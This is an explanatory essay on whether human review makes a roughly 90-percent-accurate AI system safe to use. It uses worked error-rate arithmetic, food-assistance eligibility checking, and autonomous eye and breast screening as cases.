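# When Human Review Is an Adequate Remedy for an AI System That Is About 90 Percent Accurate

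## Decision systems, suggestion systems and what "90 percent accurate" means

Human review means having a person check an automated system's output. It is a common safeguard against AI mistakes, and the law requires it for some high-risk uses. How much it helps depends on how often the system is wrong, what its mistakes look like, and how good the person is at finding them. Its effectiveness matters especially for systems that are right about nine times in ten, because they are accurate enough to be useful but wrong often enough to do real damage at scale.

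Suppose a program compares the income and household size on each food assistance application with the eligibility rules, then labels the applicant "eligible" or "not eligible". Out of 1,000 applications, it labels 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly.

Suppose the agency lets the program decide. The program's answer goes into the case file and a letter goes to the applicant. The agency is responsible for all 100 wrong answers, but nobody there notices them because nobody checks the answers. Only the applicants are left to report mistakes, and a family refused by mistake may appeal, but one approved by mistake will probably never know.

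If the agency instead lets the program only suggest, the same answer appears on a caseworker's screen, and no letter goes out until the caseworker accepts, changes or rejects it. The caseworker now makes the decision under their own name and has to notice the 100 errors, which are unmarked among 900 correct answers. The program's error rate is still 100 in 1,000, but the agency has a chance to stop some errors before they reach anyone. This takes staff time on every file, including the 900 the program got right.

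The job of noticing errors is easier to transfer than responsibility for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against adding a human to deflect accountability for what a system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) single out the worst version, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

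The errors can seriously harm applicants. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that people who wrongly lose benefits can go months without compensation, even if they regain eligibility. It also quotes Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. De Liban says the algorithm had been in use for more than a year and a half before the state had anyone on staff who could explain how it worked. Officials can't really answer for the decisions they sign if no one on staff can explain the algorithm behind them.

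### The two kinds of system and the forms between them

A *decision system* is an AI system whose output takes effect without a person approving each case. A *suggestion system* is one whose output goes to a *reviewer*, a person who accepts, changes or rejects it before it can take effect.

When the person reviewing cases goes home, a suggestion system's cases wait for them, while a decision system keeps issuing decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases a causal definition on this difference. It calls a required approval a "gate", because the process produces no effective decision without it. It calls a power to step in a "switch", because the process runs by default and the person can only redirect it.

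The idea of grading such arrangements goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its scale of ten levels of automation runs from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the person. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels, and for the benefits agency they seem clearly right. If a caseworker is on sick leave, the letters wait for approval at level 5, but at level 6 they go out when the time to veto ends.

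Newer scales use the same idea with different labels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable system to get approval before each action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow task. An agency therefore can't choose an arrangement from the 90 percent figure alone.

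Between full automation and approval of every case there are three common forms.

- **A person who can intervene while the system acts.** The agency might hold each letter for 48 hours and send it unless a caseworker objects. This is still a decision system, because silence counts as consent.
- **Selective automation.** The AI decides the cases in which it is reliable and sends the rest to a person. The agency gets a decision system for one pile of files and a person's judgment for the other.
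- **Review after the fact.** Someone audits a sample each week, or hears appeals. Baum and Laux point out that periodic review of this sort corrects the system's future behavior and comes too late for the decision already made. If the agency holds a batch of letters until someone has gone through it, that is review beforehand, however slow.

The American food assistance program, SNAP, uses several of these arrangements. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from USDA's Food and Nutrition Service to the states that run the program, describes a suggestion system in Georgia, where a bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. Illinois uses selective automation, in which a bot processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, and passes the report to a worker if it is incomplete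 or shows a change. Texas uses a decision system, in which a bot compares death records with the state's eligibility system and, if it finds a perfect match, automatically updates the case to send a notice of adverse action to a one-person household.

These bots follow fixed rules and don't learn from data. For AI, the same memo required states to get federal approval first and to explain how they would audit individual actions and monitor accuracy. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, stated more bluntly that the program's policy at the time did not allow AI to be used for decision-making. Interest has grown since then, and Axios reports that Florida lawmakers put an AI system to check eligibility for the program into the state's 2027 budget.

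Selective automation may often be a good compromise, but it depends on the system sending the right cases to a person. The EDPS gives almost the same example as the one here, a welfare eligibility system that should alert a human when, say, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. It also warns that automated systems are often poor at detecting when a case is beyond their competence, and that a system with no explicit mechanism for handing over a case may simply continue processing it.

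A system labeled as a suggestion system can work as a decision system, for example when a caseworker has twenty seconds per file and clicks "accept" on everything. This is *nominal review*, a review step that exists on paper but in which the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that when approvals are a formality, the system has more autonomy than the written policy states, so evaluators need to measure its autonomy with evidence such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject.

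### What one accuracy figure leaves out

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the system's answer is right. The *AI error rate* is the rest, 0.10 for the eligibility checker. To calculate either figure, someone must first establish the right answers, perhaps by having senior staff work carefully through the same files. Both figures describe a particular set of cases at a particular time, so a checker that scored 90 percent on last year's applications may not do so on this year's. Gaube and colleagues list drift, in which a model's performance degrades over time, among the ordinary ways these systems go wrong.

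Even a sound accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. For example, two checkers might see the same 1,000 applications, 700 from people who qualify and 300 from people who don't.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants approved (of 700) | 610 | 690 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 90 | 10 |
| Ineligible applicants refused (of 300) | 290 | 210 |
| Ineligible applicants approved | 10 | 90 |
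| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 99% |
| Specificity | 97% | 70% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that a system flags, here the share of eligible people it recognizes as eligible. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it clears, here the share of ineligible people it recognizes as ineligible. Checker A denies food money to 90 families who should have it, while Checker B's errors mostly cost the treasury money. Few people would call these systems equally good, and a reviewer would need to look for quite different things in each. With A, it makes sense for the reviewer to focus on the refusals.

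The *base rate* is how common the condition is among the cases examined, and in this example it is 70 percent. It affects overall accuracy, which is the average of the program's accuracy on eligible and ineligible applicants, weighted by the size of each group. If 90 percent of applicants were eligible, a program that approved everyone would be 90 percent accurate, with a specificity of zero. The base rate also affects how likely a single "not eligible" result is to be correct, which has to be calculated separately.

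A single accuracy figure for a whole country, however high, cannot show which groups bear the errors. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades. According to EDPS, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected. A grade below the teacher's prediction isn't necessarily wrong.

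Errors may also cluster. Say 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, with income that varies from month to month, and the checker gets 60 of them wrong but makes only 40 errors among the other 900. Overall accuracy is still 90 percent, but it is 40 percent for the self-employed and about 96 percent for everyone else. The cluster is bad for the self-employed, but it makes errors easier to find. An agency that knows about it can send those 100 files to a person and find 60 of the 100 errors. If the errors were scattered at random, the reviewer would have to search all 1,000 files.

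Finding clusters is easier when the system gives a usable confidence score with each answer. *Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough to sort cases, though. A checker that gave every answer a confidence of 90 percent would be perfectly calibrated on these applications but wouldn't help the agency decide which files to read.

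The same caution applies to the accuracy of a person and an AI working together. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation can shift how much evidence an analyst requires before declaring a match, and so change which errors the analyst makes. Evaluations that measure only overall performance would miss this change.

### The person who does the checking

People who receive automated advice can make two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a closely related problem, in which people intervene with good intentions and make the AI's decisions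 worse.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why checking a machine is hard, describes process plants and flight decks where automation leaves the human operator with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention on a source of information for only about half an hour when very little happened. Keeping a log doesn't fix this, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also do badly at taking over, because their skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fade without use. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The deeper difficulty is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible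 task". If the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, it is unclear on what basis the operator is supposed to overrule it.

The half-hour limit applies only in part to a caseworker with a queue of files, because the caseworker has to do something with every file and one error in ten is not rare. The limit should matter more as the system improves. At 99 percent accuracy, the caseworker would see one error in a hundred files, which is closer to the conditions in Bainbridge's control room. The loss of skill applies more directly. People learn to see that a suggestion is wrong by working out cases from scratch, and someone who has spent two years accepting suggestions has done little of that. The "impossible task" depends on the reviewer having nothing to add. A caseworker who can phone the applicant and ask about a missing payslip can get information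 the program doesn't have, and is in a much better position than one who sees only the form the program used.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to today's AI agents, whose users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, a pattern known as "approval fatigue". It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it is better evidence of how review gets worse than of how quickly that happens.

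A reviewer's contribution depends largely on two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI suggestions that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct AI suggestions that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer. A caseworker who reads 1,000 files, corrects 60 of the checker's 100 errors and changes 20 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 60. Gaube and colleagues would judge this review by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and their most demanding standard is that the person and AI together do better than either alone. An agency with a 90 percent accurate system and a limited number of caseworkers needs to know when review removes enough errors to justify the caseworkers' time.

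## Deciding whether 90 percent is good enough without a reviewer

The benefits agency should ask whether its checker needs a reviewer before working out what one would add. Some decision systems are wrong about one time in ten and still do more good than harm, but no accuracy threshold identifies them. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), a study of software that looks for eye disease, reports no known universally accepted threshold even for that one task, because the acceptable level depends on the context and on how common the disease is. The agency therefore has to look at its own case, starting with the process that the checker would replace.

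### What the system replaces

A checker that gets 10 percent of applications wrong is probably an improvement if caseworkers deciding alone get 15 percent wrong, but it isn't if they get 4 percent wrong. Many organizations don't know their caseworkers' error rate because nobody has asked senior staff to decide a sample of old files again, so they compare the checker with perfect accuracy instead.

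The comparison should include people the old process never reaches. If applications take three months, a family that gives up in the second month counts as a failure of the old process, even though no caseworker made an error in the family's file. The comparison should also include any useful work the old process did beyond deciding applications. A caseworker may notice that an applicant qualifies for help with heating bills, which a program that only checks food assistance rules will not do.

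### What each kind of error costs, and how many there will be

Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes design advice for AI products, tells developers to consider early on what impact they expect false positives and false negatives to have. If the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval, the two equally accurate checkers described earlier do very different amounts of harm. Counting each wrongful approval as one unit of harm, Checker A, with 90 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful approvals, does 280 units, while Checker B, with the numbers reversed, does 120.

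The number of errors of each kind depends on how common the condition is. If 1 percent of 10,000 people have the condition, a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would be expected to miss 10 of the 100 people who have it and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 who don't.

| | Affected (100 people) | Not affected (9,900 people) |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 90 | 990 |
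| System clears the person | 10 | 8,910 |

The system raises 1,080 alarms, and only 90 of them (about 8 percent) are real. Its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. A system that always output "no" would be 99 percent accurate on the same people but would miss every real case.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

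If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, half the alarms are real when 10 percent of people have the condition, and three quarters are real when 25 percent have it. An agency therefore can't assume that as many of its alarms will be real as in a trial where the condition was more common than it is among its own clients.

Whether 990 false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it prompts a letter asking for another payslip, the false alarms annoy 990 people and cost some postage. If it stops their benefits and accuses them of fraud, as an automated system in Michigan did to unemployment claimants, no one should run the system without review. The "no" answers in this example are much safer to automate, since 8,910 of 8,920 are correct, though the ten mistakes may be serious.

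### Whether someone notices the error and can undo it

Email filters and search engines can work without an appointed reviewer largely because the person affected is already looking at the output and can correct most mistakes in seconds. If a filter lets one junk message in ten into the inbox, the user has the small nuisance of deleting it. Hiding one real message in ten is much worse, because the user may not open the junk folder until a deadline has passed. Search ranking errors are easier to tolerate because the user sees several results at once and skips the bad ones, although a good page that never appears goes unnoticed.

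The food assistance checker does worse on this test because a wrongly refused family has to appeal, and a wrongful approval will probably go unnoticed.

A use can seem low-stakes when only one party's losses are counted. *AI decision-making*, Bonderud's article for IBM, quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who considers automated lending relatively low-stakes because the worst outcome is that borrowers default. That is the worst outcome for the lender, but a creditworthy person whom the system refuses may lose a house or a business. The lender never learns of the mistake because it never sees whether that person would have repaid.

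Removing the reviewer also removes a source of information about errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) makes this point about several eye-screening systems, which reach more patients by removing the clinician but lose continual feedback. An organization therefore needs another way to find the system's mistakes, such as auditing a random sample of its decisions.

### Whether errors repeat, and how many people they reach

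Suppose a system tests everyone once a year and misses 10 percent of cases. If each miss is random, the system will miss only 1 in 100 affected people two years in a row, and 1 in 1,000 three years in a row. If something fixed about the person causes the misses, the system will miss the same 1 in 10 every year. That is probably true of the self-employed applicants in the earlier example, so the checker may well refuse the same family at every renewal, and running the file through the same software again won't help.

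Volume comes last because it can change the earlier answers. At 1,000 applications the checker makes 100 errors, and a small appeals office can probably deal with those who complain. At a million it makes 100,000 errors, and the same office falls years behind, so it can no longer be counted on to reverse them in time. Errors can also accumulate within a single task when each step depends on the one before.

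### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors find it late. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which analyzes retinal photographs in a primary care office and gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine, and its accuracy was close to 90 percent.

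*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test behind that decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the photographs for the AI after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images and retinal scans of the same patients, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the AI's output. The goals, set in advance, were 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity.

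Both the AI and the readers gave a result for 819 participants. The readers found more than mild disease in 198 of them, of whom the AI flagged 173 and missed 25. The AI correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 and wrongly flagged 65. Its accuracy was 89 percent, compared with 76 percent for a system that cleared everyone. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 87.2 percent and specificity at 90.7 percent after adjusting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited.

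The true sensitivity could be below the 85 percent goal, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent. The researchers, some of whom worked for the manufacturer, also report that an almost identical system had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Part of the drop came from a stricter reference standard, and part from using the system in ordinary clinics with ordinary staff. An agency that has only a laboratory figure for its own system should expect a similar drop.

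The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, explains why the agency accepted this error rate. A false positive sends the patient to an eye specialist, and people with diabetes are supposed to have an eye exam every year anyway. A false negative may delay treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it. Most of the missed cases were also milder. The system flagged every patient above a certain level of severity, including all 16 with the most advanced form, although it missed 3 of the 19 who had swelling at the center of the retina on a scan.

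The argument about later screenings depends on why the system misses people. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 participants ten times each, and for 23 of them the system gave the same result every time. With results this consistent, a second test the same afternoon would probably repeat the first mistake. A test a year later is more useful because the disease may have advanced to a stage that the system detects reliably. Later screenings would be a much weaker safeguard for a condition that stayed equally hard to see until it did harm.

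The system compared even more favorably with existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases by the same grading standard. Fewer than half of patients kept to the recommended exam schedule, a point also made by an FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* when the agency announced its decision. If 1,000 people have the disease and half of them see an ophthalmologist, the ophthalmologists would find 365 cases even at 73 percent sensitivity. A system that screened all 1,000 during their ordinary appointments would flag about 870, minus a few whose photographs were unusable.

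A human reader could have checked each photograph, and such services exist. But Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that remote readers often look at the images days or weeks later, after the patient has gone home, and only then discover that many are too poor to grade. With human review, the program could not have given the immediate results that made it useful.

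"Autonomous" has a narrow meaning here. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the software identifies patients who need a referral and does not make a final diagnosis. A person examines the patients it flags, if they attend the appointment. Only the negative results stand without further examination, and in the trial 25 of the 581 negatives were wrong.

Very little of this applies to food assistance. A family that the checker wrongly refuses needs the money this month, so an annual rescreening would not help. No specialist reviews the refusals unless the agency arranges it.

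### Autonomous diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Three manufacturers now have FDA clearance for this kind of eye screening. The newest results come from Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, most of whom work for AEYE Health, which makes the system they tested. In three trials, the system's sensitivity was 92 or 93 percent and its specificity was between 89 and 94 percent. Only 53 to 68 percent of its positive results were correct, compared with 73 percent in the IDx-DR trial, largely because the disease was less common among participants. In the largest AEYE trial, about 12 percent had the disease, half the share in the IDx-DR trial. At the rates in that AEYE trial, screening a million people would produce about 76,000 unnecessary referrals and miss about 8,600 cases.

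The technology is still rarely used. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the two earlier systems account for less than 0.1 percent of US screenings. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) reports that fewer than 5 percent of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, even though US insurers have had a billing code for it since 2021.

Where clinics do use autonomous AI, more people get screened. The *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* (2025) says that it raised the screening rate among young patients from 49 to 95 percent. Getting flagged patients to a specialist is harder. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals. Among those with referable disease, 35.9 percent attended a specialist clinic within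 eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2 percent after standard screening. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) summarizes a US study that found a similar gap, 35.5 percent compared with 12 percent.

So AI screening seems to double or triple attendance, but most patients still don't go. This weakens the FDA's argument that a specialist will sort out the positives. Of the 500 people in the earlier example who have the disease and skip their eye exams, the system would flag about 435. If 36 percent of those attended, about 155 more people would see a specialist. That gain is useful, but much smaller than 87 percent sensitivity suggests. It also depends on the other 500 continuing to see their ophthalmologist rather than treating the AI's all-clear as a substitute.

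If they did, they could also lose the chance that an eye specialist would notice glaucoma, which these systems don't look for. In the 2018 trial, the AI gave a negative result to six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for these devices shows one adverse-event report, from 2025, which lists glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Having only one report is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who goes blind years after a false all-clear may never connect the two.

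Breast screening has gone further. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that a September 2026 certification allows software from the company Vara to report normal screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist. The software makes the "no" decisions. Cancer is rare among people who attend screening, so nearly all of those decisions should be right, as in the 1 percent example. But each wrong one is a missed cancer that may progress before the next screening, so such a system needs a far lower miss rate than IDx-DR had.

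### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

Some people think that matching the human error rate is not enough. One reason is that a fault in widely used software affects every clinic that runs it, while a careless ophthalmologist harms only their own patients. The software's errors are also correlated. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who may well see what the first missed, but a second clinic with the same software will probably give the same answer.

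The third reason is accountability. Bonderud quotes a 1979 IBM training manual which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Pearce adds that when a whole organization shares responsibility, often nobody bears it. Greater accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, because a system that is 99 percent accurate can't be held accountable either. Someone has to accept responsibility for its errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR does so by contract, and calls the arrangement exceptional.

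The counterargument is that waiting also harms people. Suppose a human process leads to 100 deaths a year, a machine available now would lead to 80, and regulators wait three years for one that would lead to 50. During the delay, 60 more people die than if the first machine had been approved. These deaths are easy to overlook because they look like the normal failures of the old process, while a death caused by the machine makes the news. Eye screening shows how far expectations of a machine can exceed human performance. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who are promoting a competing product, describe 90 percent as the meaningful threshold and treat IDx-DR's 87 percent sensitivity as a serious gap. By the figures that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists would also miss that threshold.

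The argument that an unreviewed system is better than people is persuasive when human performance has been measured on comparable cases and is worse. The system also has to beat the other options, including one in which it makes suggestions and a person decides. If the system alone would lead to 80 deaths and review would cut that to 60 without delay, we would miss the better option by comparing the system only with the old process.

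Scale and correlated errors seem to be better arguments for stronger evidence than for a higher accuracy bar. The damage is limited if one doctor is worse than expected, but if software in a thousand clinics has a true sensitivity of 80 percent when everyone believed it was 87, many patients will get a false all-clear before anyone finds out. Regulators don't yet have much of this stronger evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorization, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

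## Calculating what a reviewer adds

If *e* is the AI error rate, *c* the catch rate and *o* the wrongful override rate, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The first term is the AI's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the same sum to model a person who reads breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious spots. The sum holds however the reviewer works, but *c* and *o* are hard to determine.

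Suppose two reviewers, one careful and one hasty, each go through the eligibility checker's 1,000 applications, of which it got 100 wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Hasty reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 30% |
| Wrongful override rate | 2% | 5% |
| AI errors left in place (of 100) | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers made wrong (of 900) | 18 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 68 | 115 |

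The agency would make fewer mistakes with no review than with the hasty reviewer. People at the agency can easily miss this because the reviewer can name the 30 applicants whose cases were corrected, while nobody keeps a list of the 45 whose correct answers were changed to wrong ones.

### The break-even point

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, so *c* × *e* must exceed *o* × (1 − *e*). A 90 percent accurate system gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 9 times the wrongful override rate. With a 99 percent accurate system, it must be more than 99 times the wrongful override rate.

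A reviewer who improves one system can therefore make a more accurate one worse. If the agency replaces its checker with one that is 99 percent accurate, the careful reviewer corrects 5 of the 10 errors and wrongly changes about 20 of the 990 correct answers. That leaves about 25 wrong decisions instead of the 10 there would be without review. The reviewer is as good as before, but has far fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct answers to get wrong.

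Solving the condition for *e* shows that review helps only when the AI error rate is above *o* ÷ (*c* + *o*). That threshold is 3.8 percent for the careful reviewer and 14.3 percent for the hasty one, so the hasty reviewer would be useful with a system that was 80 percent accurate. Both figures assume that a reviewer's rates stay the same when the system changes, which is probably false. A better system may leave only the errors that are hardest to see, or its reputation may make reviewers less inclined to overrule it. The agency should measure both rates again after an upgrade.

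*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for one AI model that revises answers with help from another, and shows how much the two rates can differ. When Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 35 to 85 percent. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, though they may behave quite differently.

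Comparing accuracy before and after review doesn't show how often reviewers correct wrong answers or how often they spoil right ones. Reitich gives the example of a published test in which GPT-4 checked its own answers to 200 math problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its 9 errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or corrected all 9 and spoiled 17. In the first case, an agency would need reviewers who find more errors. In the second, it would need reviewers who leave right answers alone. To find out which problem it has, the agency must record the AI's answer, the final decision and the right answer for each case in a sample.

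### What an avoided error costs

The careful reviewer avoids 32 errors in 1,000 cases. If each review costs $2, the agency pays $2,000, or $62.50 per error avoided. Review is worth the money only if an average error costs more than that. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the general rule that review is worthwhile when its cost plus the expected loss from the remaining errors is less than the expected loss from accepting the AI's answer.

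A wrongly refused family probably loses far more than $62.50, so the careful reviewer seems worth the money. But if a reviewer costs $40 an hour, $2 pays for only three minutes per case. Before relying on the $62.50 figure, the agency needs to check that a reviewer can catch half the errors in that time.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, and weighting them differently can change whether a reviewer is worth keeping. Suppose the hasty reviewer looks only at Checker A's refusals and approves 30 of the 90 families it wrongly refused, along with 45 people it correctly refused. Errors rise from 100 to 115. But if a wrongful refusal again counts three times as much as a wrongful approval, total harm falls from 280 units to 235, so an agency that weighs errors this way should keep the hasty reviewer.

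How long a reviewer should spend on each case depends on the same quantities. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time but never reaches certainty. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and creates 600 minutes of work if missed. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI is wrong more than about 0.85 percent of the time. With a 90 percent accurate system, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per case, which leaves errors in about 0.85 percent of cases. With a 99 percent accurate system, the best checking time is less than a minute, but errors still remain in about 0.85 percent of cases, so the more accurate system saves review time without reducing the number of missed errors.

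Review only works if the reviewer knows how accurate the system is. Someone who believes that a 90 percent system is 99 percent accurate will check each case for under a minute and miss errors in about 8.5 percent of cases. That reviewer appears about 12 minutes faster per case, but the organization loses 33.5 minutes per case overall after dealing with the missed errors. Lijo's model overstates the benefit of review because it leaves out cases where the reviewer wrongly overrides a correct answer, and its one experimental test used AI reviewers. The direction of the effect seems right for people too, but the exact minutes depend on the model's assumptions.

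Lijo also calculates what would justify not checking. Someone would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent.

### Why a second 90 percent judge is not enough

Suppose the agency hires a reviewer who would get 90 percent of applications right working alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the checker's. If this reviewer always follows their own view, the checker's answers have no effect on the outcome, and 10 percent of decisions are still wrong. The reviewer corrects 90 percent of the checker's errors but also overrides 10 percent of its correct answers, and at this nine-to-one ratio review leaves the error rate unchanged.

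| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker right | 810 | 90 |
| Checker wrong | 90 | 10 |

The agency has still learned which 180 files the checker and the reviewer disagree about. Each is right in 90 of them, so always siding with one is no better than tossing a coin. But if a third judge, also independent and 90 percent accurate, decides those files, only 18 will be wrong. Adding the 10 files in which the checker and the reviewer made the same mistake gives 28 errors in 1,000, or 2.8 percent.

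The third judge reads only 18 percent of the files. At $2 a reading, the arrangement costs $2,360 and avoids 72 errors. That is about $33 per error avoided, roughly half what the agency pays with the careful reviewer alone. The same logic applies if the reviewer settles a disagreement by phoning the applicant.

An organization that worries mainly about missed cases can instead act whenever either judge raises an alarm. With two independent judges who each have 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, this rule would raise sensitivity to 99 percent but lower specificity to 81 percent. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows this trade-off in 99,013 breast X-rays. The first readers called back 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, called back another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and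 530 did not.

British breast screening uses a form of the three-judge arrangement, in which two people read each X-ray and further readers arbitrate disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing the second reader with Google's AI, using past X-rays from 45,602 women and 22 readers who arbitrated in pairs. At the center that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9 to 9.4 percent, but total reading time would still fall by an estimated 36 percent. Overall accuracy was about as good as with two human readers.

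The arbitrators were much less reliable on the hardest cases than the 2.8 percent calculation assumes. They correctly threw out 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. For 80 of those women, the cancer was originally found only between screenings or at the next one. The AI and the first reader together had flagged about a third of such later cancers, but only 8 or 9 percent were still flagged after arbitration. The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to overrule the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that someone who is right about 90 percent of ordinary files will be right about 90 percent of disputed ones.

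### When the person and the AI miss the same cases

The three-judge calculation also depends on the checker and the reviewer making unrelated errors. If both find the same applications difficult, they will agree on more wrong answers, and those files will never reach the third judge. The table holds each judge's accuracy at 90 percent, including the third judge's accuracy on disputed files, and varies only the share of cases that the checker and the reviewer both get wrong.

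| Both wrong | They disagree | Errors after the third judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | 10% |

If the reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the AI system, the agency pays for a review that corrects none of them. The two always agree, so no file reaches the third judge, and a manager could easily take that agreement as a sign that the system works well.

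Two judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes even when they work separately. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for everyone. In the benefits agency, both the checker and the caseworker may well misjudge the case of an applicant whose self-employment income changes every month.

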